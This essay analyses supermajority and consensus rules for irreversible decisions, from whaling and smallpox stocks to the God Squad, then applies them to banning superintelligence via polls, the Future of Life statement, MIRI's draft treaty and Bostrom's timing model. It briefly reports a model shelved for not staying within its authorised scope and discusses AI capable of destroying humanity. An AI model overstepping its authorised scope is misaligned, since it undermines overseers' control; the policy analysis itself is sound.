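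The three-quarters rule has protected whales that are still rare, but it has also kept the ban in place where a small hunt might do no lasting harm. In the early 1990s the IWC's Scientific Committee developed a cautious method for setting catch limits. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in 1993 when the IWC declined to adopt it. Many opponents of whaling object to killing whales however numerous they are, and the rule helps them block hunting of abundant species as effectively as hunting of endangered ones.

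Governments that wanted to hunt whales had several ways around the moratorium. Norway objected to it and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the IWC in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempted it from the moratorium. Japan withdrew its objection under pressure from the United States, then killed hundreds of whales a year under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows. In 2018 Japan proposed a package that would have allowed some commercial whaling and made it easier to change the catch rules. The IWC rejected the package by 41 votes to 27. Japan then announced its withdrawal, and in July 2019 it resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

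Japan's exit ended the country's Antarctic hunt, even though it looks like a defeat for the moratorium. Japan's commercial quota for 2020 was 383 whales, fewer than the 600 or so it had been taking each year for research. Iceland resumed whaling in June 2026 after two years without a catch. Its marine research institute recommended taking no more than 150 fin whales and 168 minke whales, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iceland resumes whale hunt despite growing protest* (2026). These numbers are small compared with the catches of the 1960s, but people may have stopped buying whale meat for reasons unrelated to the ban.

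The dispute continued at the IWC's meeting in Hobart, Tasmania, which ended on 2 October 2026. Antigua and Barbuda and several other countries introduced a resolution that opened a path back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on the last day, and the moratorium stayed in place, according to Alberts (2026), *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*. A proposal for a South Atlantic whale sanctuary also failed. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay first suggested it in the late 1990s, and this time it fell four votes short of three-quarters, according to dpa's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*. Greenpeace complained that supporters such as Finland and Luxembourg were absent, though those two votes would not have been enough.

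The sanctuary would have made little immediate difference, because the moratorium already applies there and the countries blocking the sanctuary do not hunt in those waters. But if the moratorium ever ended, the sanctuary would keep a large area closed to whalers. The three-quarters rule makes it hard both to end the existing protection for whales and to add to it.

### The smallpox stocks and the cautious choice

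The World Health Assembly has kept the last smallpox stocks by postponing their destruction. In 2011 it chose to delay for three years. In 2014 it again failed to agree on a date, and it did not set one when it discussed the stocks in 2024.

Each postponement adds to the total risk of an escape, even though it looks reversible because the Assembly can order destruction later. Suppose the two laboratories together have a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak. A five-year delay adds a risk of about 0.5%, and the 27 years since the original deadline add up to about 2.7%. An assembly could accept every delay because the added risk was small, and still run a total risk that it would have refused at the start.

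Supporters of keeping the smallpox virus can point to tecovirimat, the first drug specifically for smallpox. Scientists used live virus in developing it, and the United States approved it in 2018. If a new outbreak came from a source other than the stored virus, research with the stocks might save many lives.

Smallpox could return even if governments destroyed the stocks. In July 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, and two of them held live virus. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by post. Scientists have published the genetic sequence of smallpox, so somebody could probably build that too. This weakens the case for destroying the stocks, but also the case for keeping them, because governments could rebuild the virus if they badly needed it.

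Under a rule that favours the status quo, whether the virus is kept depends on how the Assembly words the question. Suppose 60 of 100 states want to keep the stocks and 40 want to destroy them. If destruction needs a two-thirds vote, the stocks survive. If the laboratories must destroy the stocks on a fixed date unless two-thirds vote for an extension, they are destroyed, even though 60 states want to keep them. Deciding by consensus makes this problem worse, because even a few states can block whichever option needs agreement.

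The Assembly would do better to apply the reversal test than to ask whether to change anything. Governments that oppose both a third laboratory and a reduction to one should explain why two is the right number. They may have a good answer, since neither the United States nor Russia would want the other to hold the only stock. But that reason rests on rivalry between two countries and doesn't show that keeping the virus is safer for everyone else. Going from one laboratory to none would be harder to reverse than going from two to one, because nobody could then simply ship the virus back. To choose between keeping and destroying the stocks, the Assembly has to estimate the risks of both.

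### Five votes for an extinction

The US Endangered Species Committee has a threshold that applies in only one direction. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 bars federal agencies from carrying out or approving projects likely to jeopardise a protected species. In 1978 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to stop the Tellico Dam in Tennessee, which was more than 80% complete, because the dam would wipe out a small fish, the snail darter. Less than five months later Congress created the committee to grant exemptions, as Mondaq's *God Squad Grants Endangered Species Exemption* (2026) explains. People call the committee the God Squad because it can let a species die out.

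Six of the committee's seven votes belong to federal officials: the secretaries of the interior, agriculture and the army, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. The president appoints a representative of the affected state, and if several states are affected, their representatives share one vote. An exemption ordinarily needs five votes. The members must also find that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of options that would conserve the species, and that it matters to a whole region or the nation.

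This rule passes the reversal test better than the whaling rule does, because its threshold applies to the dangerous act, whatever the status quo is. It requires five votes to approve a project that might cause an extinction, but not to protect a species.

In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the benefits of finishing it would not cover even the remaining cost. On the same day the committee exempted the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which threatened the habitat of whooping cranes downstream. The exemption's conditions included limits on water use and a $7.5m fund for the cranes' habitat.

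The committee's refusal to exempt Tellico lasted only a few months. Supporters of the dam added an exemption to a spending bill, which the Senate approved 48 to 44 and President Carter signed. The dam flooded the river in November 1979. Biologists later found snail darters in other rivers, and the government took the fish off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025, a team led by Yale scientists concluded that the snail darter had never been a separate species. The irreversible loss at Tellico was therefore smaller than people had feared, but neither the committee nor Congress knew that when they voted.

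The committee's closest vote concerned the northern spotted owl. In 1992 the Bureau of Land Management wanted to sell timber from 44 areas of Oregon forest where the owl lived. The committee allowed 13 of the sales by five votes to two, with five votes required for approval. Environmental groups sued, alleging that White House staff had privately pressed members to vote for the exemption, and in 1993 a federal appeals court held that such private contacts were illegal. The Clinton administration then dropped the exemption request.

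The owl case also shows a weakness in the five-vote rule. The six federal members work for the president, who chooses the seventh. If they all follow the president's wishes, their votes reflect one judgement, and requiring five votes instead of four adds very little protection.

The committee did not meet again until 31 March 2026. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had asked it to exempt all federally regulated oil and gas exploration and production in the Gulf of Mexico. He argued that lawsuits over endangered species made it impossible for energy companies to plan, and that the country needed the oil for its security during a war with Iran. The committee agreed unanimously. According to Nilsen (2026), in *Trump's 'God Squad' chose oil drilling over endangered species in the Gulf*, this was its fourth vote and the first on grounds of national security.

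The five-vote requirement did not affect this decision, because a separate section of the law requires the committee to grant an exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security. Several members said this left them no choice. The law sets no process for checking the finding, so in practice one official decided. Common Dreams' *'As Horrific as It Is Illegal'* (2026) quotes a conservationist who complained that members read out prepared remarks and did not deliberate.

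The species most at risk is the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf. About 50 are left. A federal review in 2020 concluded that oil and gas activity would jeopardise the species, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Dismisses Challenge To Key ESA Decision For Oil And Gas* (2026). Ships can strike the whales, seismic surveys disturb them, and a federal study estimated that the Deepwater Horizon spill killed about 17% of them. The exemption does not make extinction certain. The head of NOAA said that the exempted plans include some protections for wildlife. A later administration could also restore the legal protection, but that would not help if the whale were already extinct.

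Courts have not reversed the exemption. In November 2026 a federal district court dismissed three challenges because only appeals courts may hear them, and RTTNews' *Court Dismisses More Challenges To Security Exemption For Oil Drilling* (2026) reports that the exemption remains in effect. Environmental groups had withdrawn their petitions from the appeals court, leaving only challengers from the oil and gas industry. Nossaman's *God Squad Litigation Update* (2026) says that the appeals court will hear argument on 6 January 2027 about whether the committee may attach protective conditions to an exemption. That case could remove protections for the whale but is unlikely to add any.

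### Which decisions the thresholds changed

| Body and rule | What it blocked | What it let through | How governments avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling Commission: three-quarters to change catch rules | Lower Antarctic limits in 1964, a moratorium in 1973, a South Atlantic sanctuary | The moratorium in 1982 | Formal objections, research permits, hidden catches, leaving |
| World Health Assembly: usually consensus | A firm date for destroying smallpox virus | Repeated delays and more research | No government has needed to, but forgotten vials and synthetic DNA are outside its control |
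| Endangered Species Committee: five votes of seven for an exemption | The Tellico exemption and 31 timber sales | The Grayrocks exemption and 13 timber sales | An act of Congress in 1979, a national security finding in 2026 |

A supermajority rule changes the result only when support for a proposal falls between a simple majority and the threshold. In the clearest cases at the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the rule blocked proposals to protect whales: the 1973 moratorium proposal and the South Atlantic sanctuary. The 2006 declaration suggests that a bare majority wanted to end the later moratorium, so the rule may have preserved it then. But Japan's 2018 package would have failed under a simple majority rule too.

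There is even less evidence that the five-vote rule prevented losses. It may have stopped some of the 31 timber sales, but a simple majority would have produced the same outcome for Tellico, Grayrocks, the 13 exempted sales and the Gulf. Most of the protection came from the law's default that a project may not jeopardise a species, and from requiring members to hear evidence before they could depart from that default.

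On this evidence, the critics are right that requiring a supermajority for every change protects the status quo. Defenders can reply that the threshold should apply to irreversible acts rather than to change in general. The Endangered Species Committee's rule works this way, but the president and Congress easily bypassed the committee. The rule would have protected the Rice's whale better if the national security exemption had also required independent members to agree. It would have protected the snail darter better if Congress had needed more than a simple majority to override the committee.

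### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Three institutions are too few to show how supermajority rules usually work, and the best-known votes may not be typical. A better study would collect every vote in which a proposal won a majority but missed its threshold, across many legislatures and international bodies. People who did not know the results would judge whether passing or rejecting each proposal carried the greater risk of permanent loss. The study would give defenders of supermajority rules strong evidence if most of the failed proposals would have allowed irreversible harm, and would give it to critics if most would have prevented such harm or if the harms were reversible.

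The study would have to consider how serious the losses were as well as how many there were. Suppose a rule blocked 19 useful catch limits and one project that would have wiped out a species. The rule might still be worth having if the 19 fish stocks later recovered, but it would be much harder to defend if one of them collapsed for good.

A count of failed votes would also miss proposals that nobody put forward because they were sure to lose. Researchers could look for these in draft resolutions and diplomatic records, or compare bodies that do similar work under different rules. For example, the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission can adopt binding conservation measures by a two-thirds vote, while the commission that manages fishing around Antarctica needs consensus. If higher thresholds prevent irreversible loss, fish stocks should do better under consensus where the existing rules are already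 strict. If they mostly protect the status quo, stocks should do worse under consensus where the existing rules allow too much fishing. Both could be true, so researchers would have to record how strict the rules were at the start.

The comparison would need many fisheries, because prices, illegal catches and changes in the sea also affect how many fish survive. It would also need to include what countries did after they left or objected, since a strict limit does little to protect a species if the main fishing fleets no longer have to obey it.

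People disagree about the risks of keeping and of destroying the remaining smallpox virus, and no study of voting can settle that dispute. To settle it, governments would need good records of accidents and near misses at high-security laboratories, and an independent estimate of what further research could achieve only with live virus.

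## Who would vote on superintelligence, and which side would need the supermajority

The World Health Assembly can vote on the smallpox virus, but as of late 2026 no assembly has to vote before a company builds superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Banning superintelligence would take votes, and in the United States, home to several of the leading developers, a simple majority is rarely enough.

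| Step | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|
| Train a more capable model | The developer |
| Pass a US law against superintelligence | A majority of the House, usually 60 of 100 senators to end debate, and the President |
| Pass that law over the President's veto | Two-thirds of those voting in each house |
| Join a treaty against superintelligence | The President and two-thirds of the senators present |
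| Leave that treaty | In practice, the President alone |

These rules are older than AI, but they weigh against a ban because present law lets development continue by default. The senators from the 17 least populous states, where about 7% of Americans live, could defeat a treaty. If the Senate approved one, the president could later withdraw from it alone, as when the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote.

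In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence and to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Overriding a veto would take 290 of the 435 votes in the House and 67 of the 100 in the Senate if every member voted. A president who favoured a ban could avoid the two-thirds rule by signing an executive agreement with other governments, but the next president could cancel it just as easily.

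### Who can stop a model now

The developer can always stop its own model. In September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Nobody outside the company had a vote on the decision, it doesn't bind OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI can reverse it.

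Some developers have a board or trust that could overrule the managers. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can hold back a release. But formal power may not be enough to overrule managers. In November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days.

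The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. They can't halt a model themselves, so they would have to elect directors who were willing to. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so a high threshold protects the people who might stop development. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the other shareholders could not outvote him at any threshold.

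The European Commission has enforced the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission formally acts by a majority of its members, so 14 of 27 commissioners could take a model off the market. But they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a model and using it at home, so their power over sales would come too late if a superintelligent system were dangerous as soon as it existed.

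### Asking everyone at risk

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, objects that nobody building these systems has asked humanity whether it agrees. Sanders has similarly complained that the public has had "virtually no input" into AI (quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*).

The argument from consent begins with the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone, including people who never use it. Someone who exposes others to a serious risk normally needs their permission, and a developer has permission only from its investors, staff and customers. A surgeon, for example, needs a patient's consent to operate but not to leave her alone. If the comparison holds, developing superintelligence should require supermajority approval, but banning it should not.

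Consent from eight billion people is hard to define. If everyone had to agree, one refusal would ban superintelligence forever. If a vote is enough, the people who lose it have not consented, and the consent argument doesn't determine whether the winning side should need 51% or 90%. Supporters of AI development can also say that they never consented to a ban. Aguirre answers that waiting keeps the option open and that almost everyone would still get the benefits later. This argument from option value depends on how many people would die or suffer in the meantime.

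*The perpetual technological cage*, by a signatory of the institute's public statement, gives a different reason: unless a global consensus supports superintelligence, everyone will share the risks but only some people will share the gains. A developer could answer part of this complaint by sharing its profits, much as the winners compensate the losers in Buchanan and Tullock's theory. Sharing profits would not address the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money.

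### What would count as scientific consensus

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and strong public support for going ahead (*Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). The ban would stay in place if either condition weren't met, so those who want development would need exceptional support, which reverses the present position. The Statement doesn't specify how much support would be enough.

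Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tens of thousands of people signed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They also cite a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at all tasks.

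Whether that survey shows a consensus on safety depends on what "safe" means. If it means a chance of disaster below 10%, then 62% of the respondents considered AI safe, which is a majority but not two-thirds. Few people would board an aeroplane with a risk of crashing close to 10%. If "safe" means a chance below one in 1,000, everyone who answered 1% or 5% counts as considering AI unsafe. The organisers of a vote would have to set the acceptable risk before holding it, and scientists have no special authority over how much risk the public should accept.

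They would also have to decide who counts as an expert. Developers' employees know the systems best but may lose their jobs or shares if the ban continues. Suppose a panel has 50 members from the industry and 50 from outside. If lifting the ban takes two-thirds of the whole panel, the industry members could do it with the votes of 17 outsiders. If it takes two-thirds of each half, they would need 34. As with the smallpox inspectors, neither rule helps much if the whole panel relies on one company's safety tests.

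Scher and colleagues suggest firmer conditions for lifting a ban. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over many years. The conditions also include an established consensus that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. A long record is easier to check than a general feeling of agreement. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, a record with weaker systems can't fully establish that superintelligence is safe, and a cautious panel might never agree to lift the ban.

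### What would count as public buy-in

Pollsters have mostly asked people whether they want to stop or slow AI. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports on a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. The other respondents did not necessarily favour superintelligence, so the result is not equivalent to a vote of 64 to 5.

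In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely US voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, the question combined a temporary pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both.

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September. Respondents could say that AI was already advanced enough and development should pause, or that work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% depending on the country, and support for continuing ranged from 30.6% to 39.8%, according to a Ukrainian report on the poll, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Of the 2,064 Americans polled, 22% did not know,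 according to The Blaze.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a national survey of American adults. One question was whether developers should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. The next table compares its result with the two other American polls from September.

| Restriction | For | Against | For, among those who took a side |
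|---|---|---|---|
| Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Data for Progress) | 68% | 25% | 73% |
| Pause development of more powerful models (Public First) | 48% | 31% | 61% |
| Require independent safety standards (Quinnipiac) | 86% | 9% | 91% |

If a two-thirds threshold counted everyone, the safety standards would pass easily, the combined pause and ban would pass narrowly, and the pause alone would not even win a majority. If it counted only people who took a side, the pause would win a majority but still fall short of two-thirds. So Vermeule's distinction between counting all members and counting only those who vote would matter in a referendum on AI too.

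Quinnipiac also offered four views on the pace of development. Of those surveyed, 30% wanted developers to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Neither option has a majority, but if those who want to stop would rather slow down than carry on, slowing would beat any faster option with about 77%. If those who chose faster options prefer slowing to stopping, slowing would also beat stopping, with up to 70%. A proposal to slow down could therefore pass a two-thirds vote while a proposal to stop failed to win a simple majority.

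Whoever writes the question must also choose whether to ask about AI in general or about superintelligence. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, from 16–18 September, in which people wanted to slow AI but very few wanted to stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. These findings are compatible, since people may want better AI and still not want superintelligence. For the Statement's purposes, a question about AI in general is therefore a poor substitute for one about superintelligence.

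The Statement would also require a poll on lifting the ban, and none of these pollsters conducted one. People who oppose a pause today might still oppose superintelligence, and supporters of a pause might accept it after ten years of research. Answers may also depend on what other countries do. In the Politico poll, almost half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind in AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. These voters might accept a ban that also bound China.

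If the result can't be reversed, repeated polling favors supporters of development, because they need to win only once. Suppose 64% of the public supports lifting the ban, the threshold is two-thirds, and pollsters ask 2,000 people every month. Each poll has a 0.6% chance of reaching two-thirds through sampling error, but over ten years there is about a 53% chance that at least one will. A rule based on polls would need several in a row to reach two-thirds, or a referendum with a confirming vote later.

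The Statement doesn't say which public has to agree either. Public First surveyed Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States, which together have less than a tenth of the world's population. A worldwide vote would depend much more on people in India and China, and the Chinese government might not permit a free vote there.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has more exact rules than the Statement. It measures training runs, the computations that create or improve a model, by how many floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic calculations, they use. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

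An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Under the council, a technical body led by a Director-General would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Council decisions that the draft calls "proactive" need consensus, and each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change a limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

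| Decision | What it needs | What happens if the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the training limit | No veto from either | The old limit stays |
| Lower the limit permanently | No veto from either | The old limit stays |
| Lower the limit in an emergency | The Director-General | The old limit returns after 30 days at the latest |
| Start a run between the two limits | Written approval from both countries' inspectors | The run does not start |
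| Inspect a suspected secret site | Council consensus | No inspection takes place |
| Amend the treaty | Council consensus | The treaty stays as it is |
| Sabotage or attack a suspected project | One country's decision | The action can go ahead, and the council reviews it later |

One member can therefore block a tighter limit as well as a looser one. This matters because the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen each year to about a third of what it was the year before, according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. The draft restricts research into more efficient methods, but some might still appear. Suppose the Director-General then cuts the limit to 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If China approves the cut and the United States does not, the limit goes back to 10²⁴ FLOP after a month, even though a training run of that size can by then produce a more dangerous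 model than before.

Scher and colleagues defend consensus because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They also want a careful review to prevent overzealous officials from imposing pointless restrictions. The first reason supports consensus only for raising limits, so the treaty could require both members to approve a higher limit and let an emergency cut last until both agreed to lift it. But an overcautious Director-General could then keep lowering the limit while one member blocked the reversal of each cut. As a compromise, a cut could last a year, and one member could renew it once. This would give researchers more than 30 days to find out whether the danger was real.

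For individual training runs, the default favours caution because either country's inspectors can refuse one. The weakest rule is the one for inspecting suspected secret sites. Since the council must agree unanimously, the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Sichuan. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all the members of its executive council vote to stop it within 12 hours. A suspected government therefore can't stop an inspection alone, though the rule is untested because no country has ever requested one.

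A member could also weaken the technical body by refusing to appoint anyone to lead it. The United States similarly blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body until, in December 2019, too few remained to hear cases. MIRI's draft lets the council recall a Director-General, but if a recall counts as a proactive decision, a single member could keep a negligent director in office until the term ended.

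The draft makes up for some of these vetoes by letting countries act alone. Both countries would run their own intelligence operations, and any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it or, as a last resort, bomb it. The council could later find the attack unjustified, but an attacker with a seat on the council could presumably block that finding. A country could therefore use force more easily than it could obtain an inspection. Force may be the only way to stop a nearly complete project, but a mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed state could also cause an irreversible catastrophe.

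Adding members would make the limits harder to change in either direction. If each member independently supports a necessary cut 90% of the time, the cut passes 81% of the time with two members and 59% with five. Scher and colleagues cite flexibility as a reason to keep the council small.

They also mention a technical measure that would shift the burden without a new voting rule. Manufacturers could build locks into AI chips so that the chips keep working only while several governments renew their permission. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and a data centre needs four of the keys every month to keep running. Any two governments could shut it down by withholding their keys. Running the chips would then need the supermajority, whereas under an ordinary treaty the government that wants to stop them has to win the vote.

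### Votes for governments, not people

A council of the United States and China would represent at most about 21% of the world's population. Under the draft treaty, other governments could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they could not vote on changes. The two members might not even represent their own people. The Chinese government faces no competitive elections, and the American president opposed a ban on superintelligence in the same month that 68% of likely voters supported one.

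Giving every government one vote would not solve the problem. In the United Nations General Assembly, Nauru's vote counts as much as India's, and two-thirds of the members could represent less than a tenth of humanity. Hamilton made the same objection when each American state had one vote in Congress. The Council of the European Union deals with this by requiring a double majority for most decisions, which is 55% of the member states containing 65% of the population.

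A similar rule could keep a ban on superintelligence in place until two-thirds of governments, representing two-thirds of the world's people, agreed to lift it. India and China, which together have about 35% of the world's population, could block the change, and so could any group of more than a third of governments. This would come closer to the consent that Aguirre asks for, though it would still rely on governments to speak for their citizens.

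Some critics fear that a few powers would keep the ban for everyone else and exempt themselves. MIRI's draft binds the United States and China like any other party, but the two could jointly amend it without anyone else's agreement. They could, for example, permit a shared project to build superintelligence while still denying large chip clusters to other countries. Neither could loosen the rules without the other, so their rivalry offers some protection, but only while their interests differ. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. It let five states keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, and all five still have them.

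Scher and colleagues reply that the voting rules reflect who has power over AI, and that strong states will join only if the treaty suits their interests. Their argument probably holds for the rules on inspections and emergencies, which need quick decisions from the countries with the most chips. It is less persuasive for lifting the ban, which need not be quick. The treaty could leave routine decisions to the council but also require most of the other parties to approve any exemption or end to the ban. The United States and China would lose little by accepting this unless they expected to use the exemption themselves.

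### Who decides that a step is irreversible?

All these rules require a specific decision to vote on. Developers improve AI through many steps, such as larger training runs, better algorithms and wider access to tools, and nobody may be able to tell which step is irreversible. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, but no one could safely test whether a system met that definition. Because the irreversible step is hard to identify, the treaty's first article also prohibits activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

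Someone still has to decide whether a step is dangerous enough for the special rule to apply, and that decision needs a voting rule too. In an assembly where irreversible steps need a two-thirds majority, the voting rule for that earlier decision can determine the result.

| Members needed to declare a step irreversible | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 51 | Any 50 members can keep the step ordinary, and 51 can then approve it |
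| 67 | Any 34 members can keep a dangerous step ordinary |
| 34 | Any 34 members can declare a step irreversible and then defeat it |

The United Nations has had both kinds of trouble. Its General Assembly needs two-thirds for important questions, but a simple majority can decide that a new kind of question is important. In 1970 the Assembly voted 66 to 52 to treat giving China's seat to the government in Beijing as an important question. Members then voted 51 to 49 for giving Beijing the seat, but the proposal failed because it needed two-thirds. In the Security Council, the permanent members can't veto procedural decisions, but they can veto the decision that a question is procedural. The Soviet Union did this in 1948 to stop an inquiry into the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, and then vetoed the inquiry itself.

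Instead of using the two-thirds rule, an AI assembly could let a third of its members trigger a delay and an independent inquiry. This would resemble Ekeli's proposal for future generations and would stop a minority from defeating every new model by calling it irreversible. But delay alone is not enough if most members underestimate the danger. Small risks also add up over repeated decisions, as they do when the World Health Assembly keeps postponing the destruction of the smallpox stocks. If every new model has a 1% chance of being the irreversible step, 20 models carry a total risk of about 18%. Members could instead vote on how much total risk to accept, and stop approving models when their best estimate of the total reached that limit.

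Some steps have a clear moment for a vote, such as publishing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall all the copies. A rule requiring a supermajority before publication would be easy to apply, but it would not cover a dangerous system that its developer kept private. Scher and colleagues therefore want to intervene before training begins.

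The trigger is a fixed amount of computing because inspectors can count it in advance, whereas no one can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. This avoids an argument over each model, but it catches many harmless ones and becomes less protective as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years' time could achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The assembly would have to keep lowering the trigger to maintain the same protection, so the rule for lowering it would matter at least as much as the rule for lifting the ban.

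## What blocking AI development would cost

A vote to stop superintelligence could also cause an irreversible loss. About 170,000 people die every day, and better AI might help to cure many of the diseases that kill them. Option value favours waiting because the group can still act later, but if a ban postpones those cures by a year, acting later cannot help the people who die of those diseases in that year.

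Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes this case in the most detail. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since old age and disease will kill everyone now alive. He thinks superintelligence is more like risky heart surgery than Russian roulette, because a patient who declines the surgery still has the disease. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and he says his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

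### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom's daily figure comes to about 62 million deaths a year. The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2024, so roughly 0.76% of them die each year. Suppose superintelligence might kill everyone, and another year of safety work would make that less likely. If AI would eventually prevent a share *s* of all deaths, a year's delay costs 62 million × *s* lives. If the delay lowers the risk of extinction by *d*, it saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives on average. Delay therefore saves more lives than it costs if

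**d > 0.76 percentage points × s.**

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk that makes up for them |
|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| Half | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| One in ten | 6.2 million | 0.08 points |

Slow clinical trials do not reduce this loss. If cures take ten years to reach patients after AI is launched, launching it a year later still delays them by a year. But *s* should include only deaths that people could not prevent without superintelligence. If ordinary research and narrower AI tools would cure a disease just as soon, a ban on superintelligence would not delay the cure.

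The calculation also counts all deaths equally. Many of the people who die in a given year are old and, with ordinary medicine, would live only a few more years if they were saved, while extinction would take decades from the average person. Counting years of life instead of lives would then favour delay. But if AI could reverse ageing, an 85-year-old would lose about as much by dying as a child would.

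### Bostrom's model

Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would reverse ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 1,400 years. The average person now has about 40 years left. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, *x* would have to be below 33%.

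*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculates the delay that maximises life expectancy. It assumes that safety research reduces the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying during the delay.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
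| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The longest waits come when progress on safety is slow but not negligible. If safety improves quickly, the work is soon done, and if it hardly improves, waiting achieves little.

These delays depend heavily on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. That rate gives people the right average of 40 more years, but it is more than three times the actual death rate of 0.76%, because most people now alive have not reached the ages at which death is common. The model therefore exaggerates how many people die during a short delay.

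Under the rule behind the table, people should wait until the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards and λ is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year, λ is about 0.105. With Bostrom's death rate, it is then best to launch when the risk falls to 19%, but with the actual death rate it is best to wait until the risk is about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, using the actual rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive will be older by then.

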